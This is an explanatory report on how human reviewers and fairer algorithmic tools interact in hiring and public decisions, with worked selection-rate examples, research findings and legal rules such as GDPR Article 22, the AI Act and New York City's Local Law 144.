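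Barach tested this on census records, using high income as a stand-in for a successful job application. Of 14,653 decisions, 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances in the second scoring. Reviewing the top 1% of the list found half of these, but finding 80% required reviewing 34% of all decisions. At ten minutes per review, a batch of 1,000 applications would take about two hours at the 1% level and about 57 hours at the 34% level.

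Reviewers are more useful when they are given a list with a higher proportion of unfair cases. About 45% of the cases in the top 1% were harmful rejections. If a reviewer with the average sensitivity and criterion from the pay-rise experiment checked such a list, about 80% of their objections would be correct, compared with 9% when only 20 of 1,000 outputs are unfair. This is because the list contains far fewer fair outputs to question by mistake, while the reviewer's sensitivity stays the same.

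The test is partly circular, however, because a rejection counts as harmful only if the checker's own second scoring reverses it. By that definition, an employer could find every harmful rejection by reviewing only the 0.9% that changed, without using the ranking. The figures therefore don't measure any discrimination that the second scoring misses.

A second scoring can miss much of the disparity between men and women. When Barach reversed every decision that the second scoring changed, women's selection rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's, still far below the four-fifths threshold. Education and working hours, which the checker treated as legitimate factors, also differed between the sexes. Barach trained the system under test, so the results may not carry over to commercial hiring tools.

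The ranking may itself treat groups unequally. Sex lowered women's scores by 8.0 points on average, while race lowered non-white people's by 4.3. Ranking people by the size of the effect will therefore tend to put a woman above a non-white man even if both lost an interview because of bias. Barach does not report whether the checker finds harmed people equally often in each group, so an employer should test this before using the checker to decide who gets human review.

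Random checks of the remaining cases offer some protection, but not much when errors are rare. If 1,000 applications include nine harmful rejections and reviewing the top 1% of the list catches about half, a random sample of 50 other files has only about a one-in-five chance of containing another. The TechDispatch recommends sampling that represents different groups and includes more cases where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. The employer should also hold back the sampled decisions until someone has reviewed them, because a correction may not help an applicant once the job is filled.

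## What happens when a fairer system and a human reviewer are combined?

When a recruiter reviews a tool's recommendations, three numbers determine each group's final selection rate. Let *r* be the share of the group that the tool recommends, *a* the share of those recommendations that the recruiter reverses, and *b* the share of the tool's rejections that the recruiter reverses. The final rate is

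r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b

The first part counts people the tool recommended and the recruiter kept. The second counts people the tool rejected and the recruiter added.

| Case | Group | Tool recommends (r) | Recommendations reversed (a) | Rejections reversed (b) | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased tool, even-handed review | Men | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Biased tool, even-handed review | Women | 40% | 10% | 10% | 42% |
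| Fair tool, uneven review | Men | 45% | 10% | 10% | 46% |
| Fair tool, uneven review | Women | 45% | 20% | 5% | 38.75% |

With the biased tool, the gap shrinks only from 10 points to 8. When *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, review multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b, which here is 0.8. Review like this would close the gap only if *a* and *b* added up to 100%, and the tool's recommendation would then have no effect on anyone's chances.

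With the fair tool, the recruiter creates a gap of 7.25 points. The selection-rate ratio is 0.84 in both cases, so an employer that looks only at the shortlist cannot tell whether to fix the tool or the review. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study in which people assessed gender-balanced lists of candidates generated by AI. The lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but the bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences.

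To close a gap and still use the tool, a recruiter has to reverse different shares of decisions for men and women. With the biased tool, women would reach 50% if the recruiter reversed 23% of women's rejections and 10% of men's.

Frequent overrides can greatly narrow a gap between two groups, even when reviewers override each type of recommendation at the same rate for both. In Allegheny County, the racial gap was 7.1 points when workers used the tool, compared with 17.9 for the tool alone. Given the corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues, the results would have been almost exactly the same if, in both groups, workers had reversed 37% of the recommendations to investigate and 23% of the recommendations not to. The totals are not enough to determine whether they did so.

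### When is it fair to reverse more decisions for one group?

A reviewer who applies the same standard to everybody can still reverse a tool's decisions at different rates for different groups. Suppose again that a tool shortlists 60% of applicants without a career gap and 20% of those with one. A recruiter rereads every rejected application with a gap and finds that half of these applicants are as suitable as the people on the shortlist.

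| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| On the tool's shortlist | 280 (56%) | 220 (44%) |
| Rejected applicants with a career gap | 40 | 160 |
| Added by the recruiter | 20 | 80 |
| On the final shortlist | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Share of all rejections reversed | 9% | 29% |

The recruiter reverses women's rejections three times as often as men's, which completely closes the gap between women and men. Yet the recruiter is correcting the tool's errors, since men and women with career gaps are equally likely to get a second look and the reason for each reversal is in the file.

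Suppose the recruiter notices that women are behind and adds 80 of them without rereading the men's files. A rejected man whose file matches an added woman's has been treated worse because of his sex, which is ordinarily direct discrimination. The employer would need to rely on the narrow exception for positive action, which is unlikely to cover adding women until the numbers match.

A recruiter can test a reversal by asking whether the decision would be the same for an applicant of the other sex with the same file. This is close to what Corrêa and colleagues call individual fairness, which requires similar results for people with the same attributes. Group fairness compares overall results between groups. The recruiter in the career-gap example achieves both, but the two can conflict when qualifications differ between groups.

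If a recruiter reverses 20% of a tool's recommendations of women and 10% of its recommendations of men, the recruiter may be prejudiced, or the women the tool recommended may have been twice as likely to be unqualified. The difference in reversal rates is a reason to examine the files, which may show that the recruiter's decisions were justified.

Discrimination by a human reviewer can be harder to recognise when it is well intended. At Jobindex, recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in only 13 of 87 job categories. They contacted men at a higher rate in several fields where most of the CVs belonged to women, including nursing. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have tried to compensate for the imbalance in those fields. If they did so by favouring men over equally suitable women, wanting a more mixed workforce would not by itself make that lawful.

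### Why withholding sex from the tool can increase the gap

Developers often withhold a protected characteristic from a tool to make its recommendations fairer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2025) uses a formal model and a laboratory experiment, and finds that when a person makes the final decision, withholding the characteristic may fail to reduce disparities and can increase them.

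For example, an employer's records show that among applicants with a certain kind of file, 65% of men and 55% of women do well in the job. Equal numbers of men and women have such files, so the average is 60%. A recruiter wrongly believes that the difference between men and women is 20 points. The table shows the estimates that the final decision would be based on.

| | Tool decides alone | Recruiter decides with the tool's estimate |
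|---|---|---|
| Tool knows the applicant's sex | Men 65%, women 55% | Men 65%, women 55% |
| Tool does not know it | Men 60%, women 60% | Men 70%, women 50% |

If the tool decides alone, withholding applicants' sex from it removes the gap between men and women. But the recruiter can see each applicant's sex and assumes that the tool's 60% estimate is an average of different rates for men and women. Acting on a mistaken belief about that difference, the recruiter splits the estimate into 70% for men and 50% for women, which is twice the gap in the records. When the tool provides separate estimates for men and women, the recruiter has no reason to adjust them.

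The example relies on four assumptions:

- The recruiter knows the applicant's sex.
- The recruiter believes that the groups differ by more than the records show.
- The recruiter trusts the tool's estimates and knows whether they already take sex into account.
- The recruiter wants the best applicant and has no separate preference for men.

The result depends on these assumptions. A recruiter who believed that men and women were equally likely to do well would leave both estimates at 60%. A recruiter who shared that belief but disliked hiring women might deduct 10 points from every woman's estimate. The gap would then be 20 points if the tool knew the applicant's sex and 10 if it did not, so withholding that information from the tool would narrow the gap. Gillis and colleagues therefore model both beliefs and preferences. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people's stated preferences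 mattered about equally whether or not the tool used gender and nationality, so the effect may not appear in every setting.

The example is a poor argument for giving tools data on sex. A tool that scores a woman lower than a man with the same file is likely to discriminate directly, even if its estimates match the records. An employer would do better to hide applicants' sex from the recruiter as far as possible. If testing shows that a score of 60% means the same for men and women, the employer can also tell recruiters this, so they have less reason to adjust scores themselves.

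Even an unprejudiced reviewer may have a reason to treat groups differently. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2017) considers a reviewer who sees both the tool's output and the applicant's group, and cares only about making correct decisions. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, and a tool recommends 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in each group. Its error rates are then equal across groups, but 80% of the people it recommends from group A are qualified, compared with 50% of those from group B. A recruiter who wants at least a 60% chance that an applicant is qualified would accept the recommendations for A and reject those for B.

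Morgan and Pass prove that some version of this conflict is unavoidable unless the groups have nearly equal base rates or the tool can perfectly separate qualified from unqualified people. EU law does not excuse the recruiter, because better predictions are no defence to direct discrimination. Hiding the group from the recruiter solves the mathematical problem, because equal error rates stay equal if the recruiter's decision depends only on the tool's output. But a reviewer who considers only that output can contribute very little.

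### Designing a tool for an uneven reviewer

A developer can also plan for a reviewer who follows the tool for some groups and ignores it for others. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) looked for tools that cannot make a reviewer's decisions less fair, whichever recommendations the reviewer follows. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in the share of qualified people selected.

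Suppose a recruiter working without a tool selects 60% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women. The table compares two tools that each treat men and women equally.

| The recruiter follows the tool | Tool recommends 70% of each group | Tool recommends 50% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Men 60%, women 40% | Men 60%, women 40% |
| Only for men | Men 70%, women 40% | Men 50%, women 40% |
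| Only for women | Men 60%, women 70% | Men 60%, women 50% |
| Always | Men 70%, women 70% | Men 50%, women 50% |

The 70% tool is fair on its own but can widen the gap from 20 points to 30. The 50% tool cannot widen it, because its rate lies between the two rates the recruiter would have chosen.

Ge and colleagues prove that a tool has this guarantee only if it meets three conditions. Its gap must be no larger than the recruiter's. For every type of file, it must recommend candidates from the disadvantaged group at least as often as the recruiter would have selected them, and candidates from the advantaged group no more often. If the recruiter is perfectly fair, only a tool that copies the recruiter's choices meets these conditions, because any other recommendation could open a gap if the recruiter followed it unevenly.

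Under the guarantee, the tool cannot help a type of man whom the recruiter underrates, because it is not allowed to recommend such men more often. Ge and colleagues also show that a tool sometimes cannot have the guarantee, be fair on its own and be more accurate than the reviewer at the same time. They suggest that it may then be better to drop the requirement that the tool be fair on its own. That would be legally risky if the tool applied different rules to men and women with the same file. One rule for both sexes may be enough if the recruiter rates women lower than men for every type of file.

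Ge and colleagues tested the idea on sentencing records from Virginia, which introduced a risk tool in 2002 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. They estimated how each judge had decided before the tool, then simulated alternative tools for 170 judges. A tool built to be as accurate as possible made 54% of the judges less fair. One built to be accurate and fair in isolation improved fairness on average but made 14% of the judges less fair. The guaranteed design made only two judges less fair, by a negligible amount.

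The simulation assumed that judges would follow a new tool in the same cases as the old one. The guarantee holds without that assumption, but it requires a good estimate of how each person decides alone. A court with years of records may have such an estimate, but an employer will not have one for a newly hired recruiter.

Ge and colleagues cite earlier research by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that Virginia's judges relied on risk scores unevenly. Judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities rose in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence.

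### When both safeguards fail together

A fairer system and a human reviewer together offer much more protection if they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 qualified women apply and a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20 of them. A recruiter who catches 75% of these errors, whatever their cause, would reinstate 15 of the women and miss 5.

But suppose the tool rejected 16 of the 20 because of career gaps, and the recruiter also sees a gap as a sign of low commitment. The recruiter might recover only 2 of those 16 and 3 of the other 4. The shortlist would be missing 15 qualified women. An employer that had measured the recruiter's performance on other kinds of mistakes would expect it to be missing only 5.

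This kind of overlap is likely when a tool learns from the decisions of the people who later review its output, or of colleagues who think alike. Jobindex trained its system on how candidates responded when recruiters contacted them about a job, so the system could learn only from candidates whom recruiters had chosen to contact. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the system's preference for men may date from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. Hiding those details from recruiters now does not remove the effect of earlier choices on the model.

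Cleaning the historical data may not be enough, because a bias shared by a model and its reviewers can also start with the model. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes research in which language models developed preferences between invented social groups that had no history of prejudice and did not differ in quality. Reviewers can then adopt a model's bias, and their decisions can enter the data that train the next model.

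A fairer system and a human reviewer are more independent safeguards when the reviewer has different information from the system, did not supply its training labels and forms a judgement before seeing its output. Each can also correct the other's faults. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills gave teams of American child-protection workers access to a risk score for a randomly selected share of 4,681 reports about children. They estimate that the workers prevented the tool from causing disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children, while the tool reduced the workers' unusually frequent investigations of low-risk Black children.

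Access to the score also reduced hospital admissions for children's injuries by 21%, without increasing the number of investigations. Gaps in harm between groups roughly halved, but the reductions were not statistically significant, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The comparison with the tool alone is an estimate, because letting the tool decide by itself was not legally or practically possible. Still, the trial gives good reason to think that a tool trained on biased data and workers with their own biases can make better decisions together than separately.

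### Who should look for what

Testing the system works well for patterns that are measurable across many cases, such as lower scores for women or more errors on foreign diplomas. Reviewers are more useful for facts that are unusual, recent or missing from the data. For example, an applicant may have kept a nursing licence up to date during a career gap, or a referee may explain a sudden resignation.

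Grimon and Mills's trial suggests how the combination can work. The score summarised past child-welfare records that the workers could already consult. Notes from the workers' discussions indicate that teams with the score paid more attention to matters it did not capture well, such as family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, including those where workers said they were uncertain. The score may have reduced the time workers spent searching through the family's history and left them more time for the current allegation.

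Gaudeul and colleagues similarly propose, based on their workshops with professionals and experts, exploring ways to limit overrides to factors that only a person can judge. The professionals believed that they were better than an AI at assessing an applicant's "soft" attributes. Recruiters can reasonably make these assessments, but prejudice can easily influence them. An employer could therefore accept an override based on personal judgement only if the recruiter supports it with a job-relevant fact that can be checked, such as "she has managed a night shift", rather than an impression such as "she would not fit in".

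Some problems need both a human reviewer and a change to the system, as when a recruiter spots a misread foreign degree and the developer checks everyone else who holds it. The recruiter and developer therefore have to tell each other what they find and what they correct. Suppose the developer changes the tool in the career-gap example so that it shortlists 60% of applicants with a gap, the same as everyone else. The recruiter had been compensating for the old tool by reversing half of its rejections of people with gaps. If nobody tells the recruiter about the change and the reversals continue, 80% of applicants with a gap will reach the shortlist, putting those without one at a disadvantage. The final rates will be 68% for women and 62% for men.

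### Learning from overrides

Developers can use overrides to improve the next version of a tool. If recruiters repeatedly correct the tool's assessment of the same foreign degree, the developer has found a fault and examples to help fix it. But an override shows only that a recruiter disagreed with the tool, and the recruiter may have been wrong.

Retraining a tool on final decisions can build a reviewer's prejudice into the tool. The table continues the example of the fair tool and the uneven recruiter, on the assumption that each new version recommends men and women at the previous round's final rates and that the recruiter's reversal rates stay the same.

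| Version | Tool recommends | Final rates after review |
|---|---|---|
| First | Men 45%, women 45% | Men 46.0%, women 38.8% |
| Second | Men 46.0%, women 38.8% | Men 46.8%, women 34.1% |
| Third | Men 46.8%, women 34.1% | Men 47.4%, women 30.5% |

The gap more than doubles in three rounds, even though the recruiter does not become more prejudiced. If the process continued, the rates would approach 50% for men and 20% for women.

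Under the same assumptions, the even-handed recruiter would reduce the biased tool's gap from 10 points to 8.0, 6.4 and then 5.1. The same thing would happen if the recruiter reversed a random 10% of decisions. A shrinking gap therefore does not show that learning has occurred or that the overrides were correct.

If recruiters accept nearly every recommendation, the final decisions are mostly the tool's outputs. Training on those decisions is then close to letting a model label its own data. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) cites research finding that this practice can amplify existing bias.

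The effect of biased decisions also depends on what the new model learns to predict. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on a biased person's decisions may inherit the bias or reverse it. Suppose men and women have identical files, and 60% of each group would do well in the job. An interview, which leaves no record in the data, splits each group into a stronger half and a weaker half. People in the stronger half have an 80% chance of doing well, and those in the weaker half have a 40% chance. A biased recruiter hires all the men but only the stronger women. The table shows what three models would learn.

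| What the model learns to predict | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the recruiter hires the person | 100% | 50% |
| Whether the person does well, using only people hired | 60% | 80% |
| Whether the person does well, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 60% | 40% |

The first and third models inherit the recruiter's bias. The second favours women, because the women who got past the recruiter were better than their files suggested. None of the three finds the true rate of 60% for both groups.

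Reversal requires that the employer observe performance only for people it hires, that the recruiter hold women to a higher standard and use relevant information the model lacks, and that performance records be unbiased. If managers underrate the women they employ, the second model may reproduce that bias instead. Rambachan and Roth also assume plentiful data. If only a handful of women are hired, chance could easily outweigh the effect.

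The same mechanism can penalise a group that reviewers have favoured. If recruiters hire women with weaker interviews to increase the number of women hired, those women will on average perform less well in the job than men with identical files. A model trained on job performance may then score all women lower, including those who would have been hired anyway. This gives employers a practical reason, besides the legal one, to base reversals on errors in individual files.

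Before using recruiters' overrides for training, a developer should have different people reassess a sample of the original decisions without seeing the tool's output. The sample should include accepted recommendations, because there is no override when the tool and the recruiter make the same error. Where possible, the developer should also check how applicants later performed, and record rejected applicants' performance as unknown rather than as failure.

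The reason for each override also matters when the decisions are used to train a model. Suppose a recruiter adds ten applicants after speaking to their referees, and seven of them happen to list rowing as a hobby. A model trained on the new decisions without the references may learn to favour rowers. The developer can add a field for references, if the employer will have them for future applicants, or leave those ten overrides out of the training data.

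## Can having a human reviewer weaken the other protections?

Some legal duties cover only decisions that a machine makes alone, or tools that largely determine a decision. An organisation may therefore avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, even one who changes nothing. Equality law still applies, but people may lose information and the right to contest a decision, both of which would help them rely on that law.

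### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's two examples are automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

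The protections in Article 22 apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that on a literal reading, any nominal human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. If a tool rejected 900 of 1,000 job applicants, that reading would exclude the rejections even if a recruiter had confirmed the whole list with one click. Organisations therefore have a reason to add someone who merely approves the outputs.

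Regulators reject that reading. Corrêa and colleagues explain that guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires review by a person with "the authority and competence to change the decision", not a "token gesture". An applicant who receives only a rejection letter can hardly tell which kind of review took place.

A careful recruiter will nearly always agree with an accurate tool, so very frequent agreement is not a reliable sign that the decision is really automated, although some guidance treats it as one. A company could also lower its agreement rate by having staff reverse a few decisions at random. Better evidence would be how long reviewers spend on each file, whether they consult information that the tool lacks, and whether they can reverse an output without a manager's permission.

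The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. When the applicant asked about the data behind the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been responsible for any decision.

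Having a person at the end of the process is therefore not enough if the score effectively determines the outcome. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells scores for job applicants. However, the court set no threshold for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads to refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case, and a lender that gives a score much less weight could still fall outside the ruling.

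In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely". It is separate from the AI omnibus that became law in July 2026.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

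Duties under the AI Act generally depend on a system's purpose, so having a recruiter make the final decision does not by itself exempt a hiring tool. But Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use listed in Annex III if it meets at least one of four conditions and poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions.

| What the system does | Example in hiring |
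|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Puts CVs into a standard format |
| Improves the result of work a person has completed | Corrects the grammar in an interviewer's notes |
| Detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Points out that a recruiter marked one applicant unusually harshly |
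| Performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Translates a foreign reference |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their likely performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by predicted performance therefore remains high-risk even if recruiters check its rankings.

Tools that prepare what the recruiter reads are the harder cases. Suppose a language model shortens each application to half a page and tends to leave out the reasons for career gaps. The provider might argue that the model only prepares the file, although the omission could decide who gets an interview. An authority could reply that the summary materially influences the outcome, or that picking out an applicant's main strengths amounts to profiling.

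The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasons before selling the system and give them to the authorities on request. If it wrongly decides the system is exempt, the employer may receive a tool whose provider has not carried out the act's checks for bias and robustness. Like the other high-risk rules for Annex III systems, Article 6(3) will apply from December 2027.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

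The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision through profiling.

The UK now permits most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use special-category data, such as ethnicity or health. A company therefore has less need for a nominal reviewer to make its process lawful, but it could still use one to avoid providing the safeguards.

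Writing "meaningful" into the statute makes it harder to defend a recruiter who approves 900 rejections with one click. The UK's data protection regulator had already taken this view under the old law. The act does not define the term, but it lets ministers make regulations about what counts. Green found that none of the earlier policies calling for meaningful oversight defined it precisely either.

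### New York City's hiring law

The scope of New York City's Local Law 144 depends on how much weight an employer gives to a tool. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion (New York City Council, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021). The council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

The city's NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed that phrase to three situations:

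- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

Suppose an employer averages a tool's score with a recruiter's rating, weighting them equally. The tool gives applicant A 50 points and applicant B 90, while the recruiter gives A 75 and B 70. B wins by 80 to 62.5, although the recruiter preferred A. The employer could claim that the law does not apply because the tool counts for no more than the recruiter. If someone objected that the tool overruled the recruiter, the employer could answer that the recruiter had only given a rating, not reached a conclusion.

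If the law applies, an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The audit reports selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It also reports each group's "impact ratio", which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

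The city's own example, with 2,571 fictional applicants, shows why the combinations matter. The ratio for women is 0.98 and the lowest for any racial group is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. The tool selected seven of only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but must still report the group's size and selection rate and justify the omission.

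A different calculation applies to tools that score applicants. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so it can miss a large gap at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the top 100 applicants and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

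*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that New York City's AI hiring law does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity. The law also does not guarantee applicants a human decision. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out of a tool by requesting an alternative process, but under the city's rule, employers do not have to provide one.

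### What happened to the audits

*Null Compliance* (2024), for which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters' involvement puts the tool out of scope. Jacob Metcalf, a co-author, said that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over that decision, as reported by NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. The study cannot establish how many employers used human involvement as their reason.

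Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though not all such software falls under the law.

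Some of the audits showed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit may contain little or no information about how that employer's own applicants fared. When there are too few real cases, auditors may use test data, as they did in 16% of reports. At least one of these audits used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how the tool treats anyone.

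Of the audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for racial groups or combinations of race and sex. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, so even the better ratios are uncertain. For example, if a tool selects 50% of men and 180 of 400 women, women's impact ratio is 0.90. If another 100 applicants did not state their sex and were all women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.72, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.12, if it selected them all.

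Using this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data belonged to each group in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are worst cases, so they do not show how many tools had an adverse impact, but they undermine any claim that an audit has cleared a tool. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants.

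Enforcement was weak too. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner in charge, told the city council that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also described an "education-first approach" and reported few complaints. But applicants can complain about a missing audit only if they know that an employer used a tool.

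The New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right agency, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance.

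The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and employers have reason to expect closer scrutiny. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more staff and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement will help with missing and faulty audits, but the city would have to change its scope test to cover a tool whose output counts exactly as much as the recruiter's judgment.

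### Blame without control

Human review can also weaken protection inside an organisation, where the person who approves an output may take the blame for decisions made higher up. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers did investigate poorly, but no detective could have changed the department leaders' decision to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

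The promise of review can also make a flawed tool easier to adopt. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and received warnings about the tool's limits. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because courts have no reason to use scores that aren't allowed to change any sentence. If the scores are allowed to change sentences, Green argues, the court should have examined more closely whether they were good enough.

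Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Officials in such cases used human review to defend a tool, but they might have kept the tool without that defense. *Loomis* comes close to proving otherwise, because the court made judges' discretion a condition of its approval.

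### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm that gave applicants without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. It sent the highest-scoring applications to officials, who checked them manually for fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), those officials received no information about why an application had scored high.

Officials could therefore check a family's paperwork but not why that family was chosen. Even perfect checks would not have corrected a biased selection. Suppose 10% of families in each group have made a mistake on their forms, and officials catch every mistake in the files they receive.

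| | Dutch families | Non-Dutch families |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sent for checking | 100 | 300 |
| Mistakes found | 10 | 30 |
| Mistakes never checked | 90 | 70 |

Every finding is correct, yet non-Dutch families are three times as likely to face a demand for repayment. The officials would see the same 10% error rate in both groups. They would need to know how the system selected families, or see figures for the families it did not select, to notice the disparity.

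An explanation might have helped, because an official who read that nationality had raised a score could have objected to that single file. But many families would have suffered even with a fair algorithm. The authorities applied the benefit rules so strictly that a small mistake or a missing document could cost parents a whole year's benefit, and Dutch courts accepted this until 2019. A separate fraud team also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency.

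Afterward, it was mostly institutions that were held accountable. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

### Green's alternative

Green surveyed 41 policies on public-sector algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 relied on human discretion and seven called for meaningful human input. Green argues that all three approaches fail because, according to most research, people cannot reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring oversight then gives false reassurance and protects the agencies and companies that chose the tool.

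Green instead proposes two-stage "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify in writing using an algorithm for an important decision. It would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and does not violate fundamental rights, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then have to publish this justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

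The first stage would have been useful in the Dutch case. If the agency had been required to test its officials' checks before relying on them, it would have had to consider whether someone who did not know the reason for a flag could tell that it was discriminatory.

Producing the evidence needed for approval may require a trial on real people, as in Amsterdam, so a strict ban on use before approval would need an exception for limited trials. Agencies should also compare a tool with the process it would replace, which in Amsterdam was biased too.

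Public approval can also fail to protect minorities, because a majority may accept a tool that mainly harms them, so a vote cannot replace equality law. Green's proposal also concerns governments, and private employers have no equivalent public process. New York's experience suggests that only requiring employers to publish information is a weak substitute when they decide for themselves whether the rule covers them and no result counts as a failure.

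### Why keep reviewers?

Green's critique concerns people who judge individual outputs, not those who monitor a system or decide whether to use it, and Green does not want to abolish human involvement. The critique relies on research up to 2021, and the later results from Allegheny County and Jobindex are more favourable to reviewers who have information the tool lacks.

Some arguments for human reviewers, such as dignity, do not depend on how many errors the reviewers catch. People often find it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and a human reviewer can listen to an applicant and answer for the decision. But a reviewer who spends ten seconds on a file does little to protect the applicant's dignity, so this argument applies only when the reviewer talks with the applicant.

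People also have circumstances that no general rule anticipates. In an example from Corrêa and colleagues, an employee misses deadlines after a bereavement. The law sometimes requires employers to consider such circumstances. EU law, for example, requires them to make reasonable accommodation for disabled people, and an employer cannot tell from a timed online test alone what a particular applicant needs.

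Appeals need people as well, because someone must have the power to consider new facts and change the result. Green argues that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to exercise that right. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but removing them would leave a wrongly rejected applicant with little recourse except going to court.

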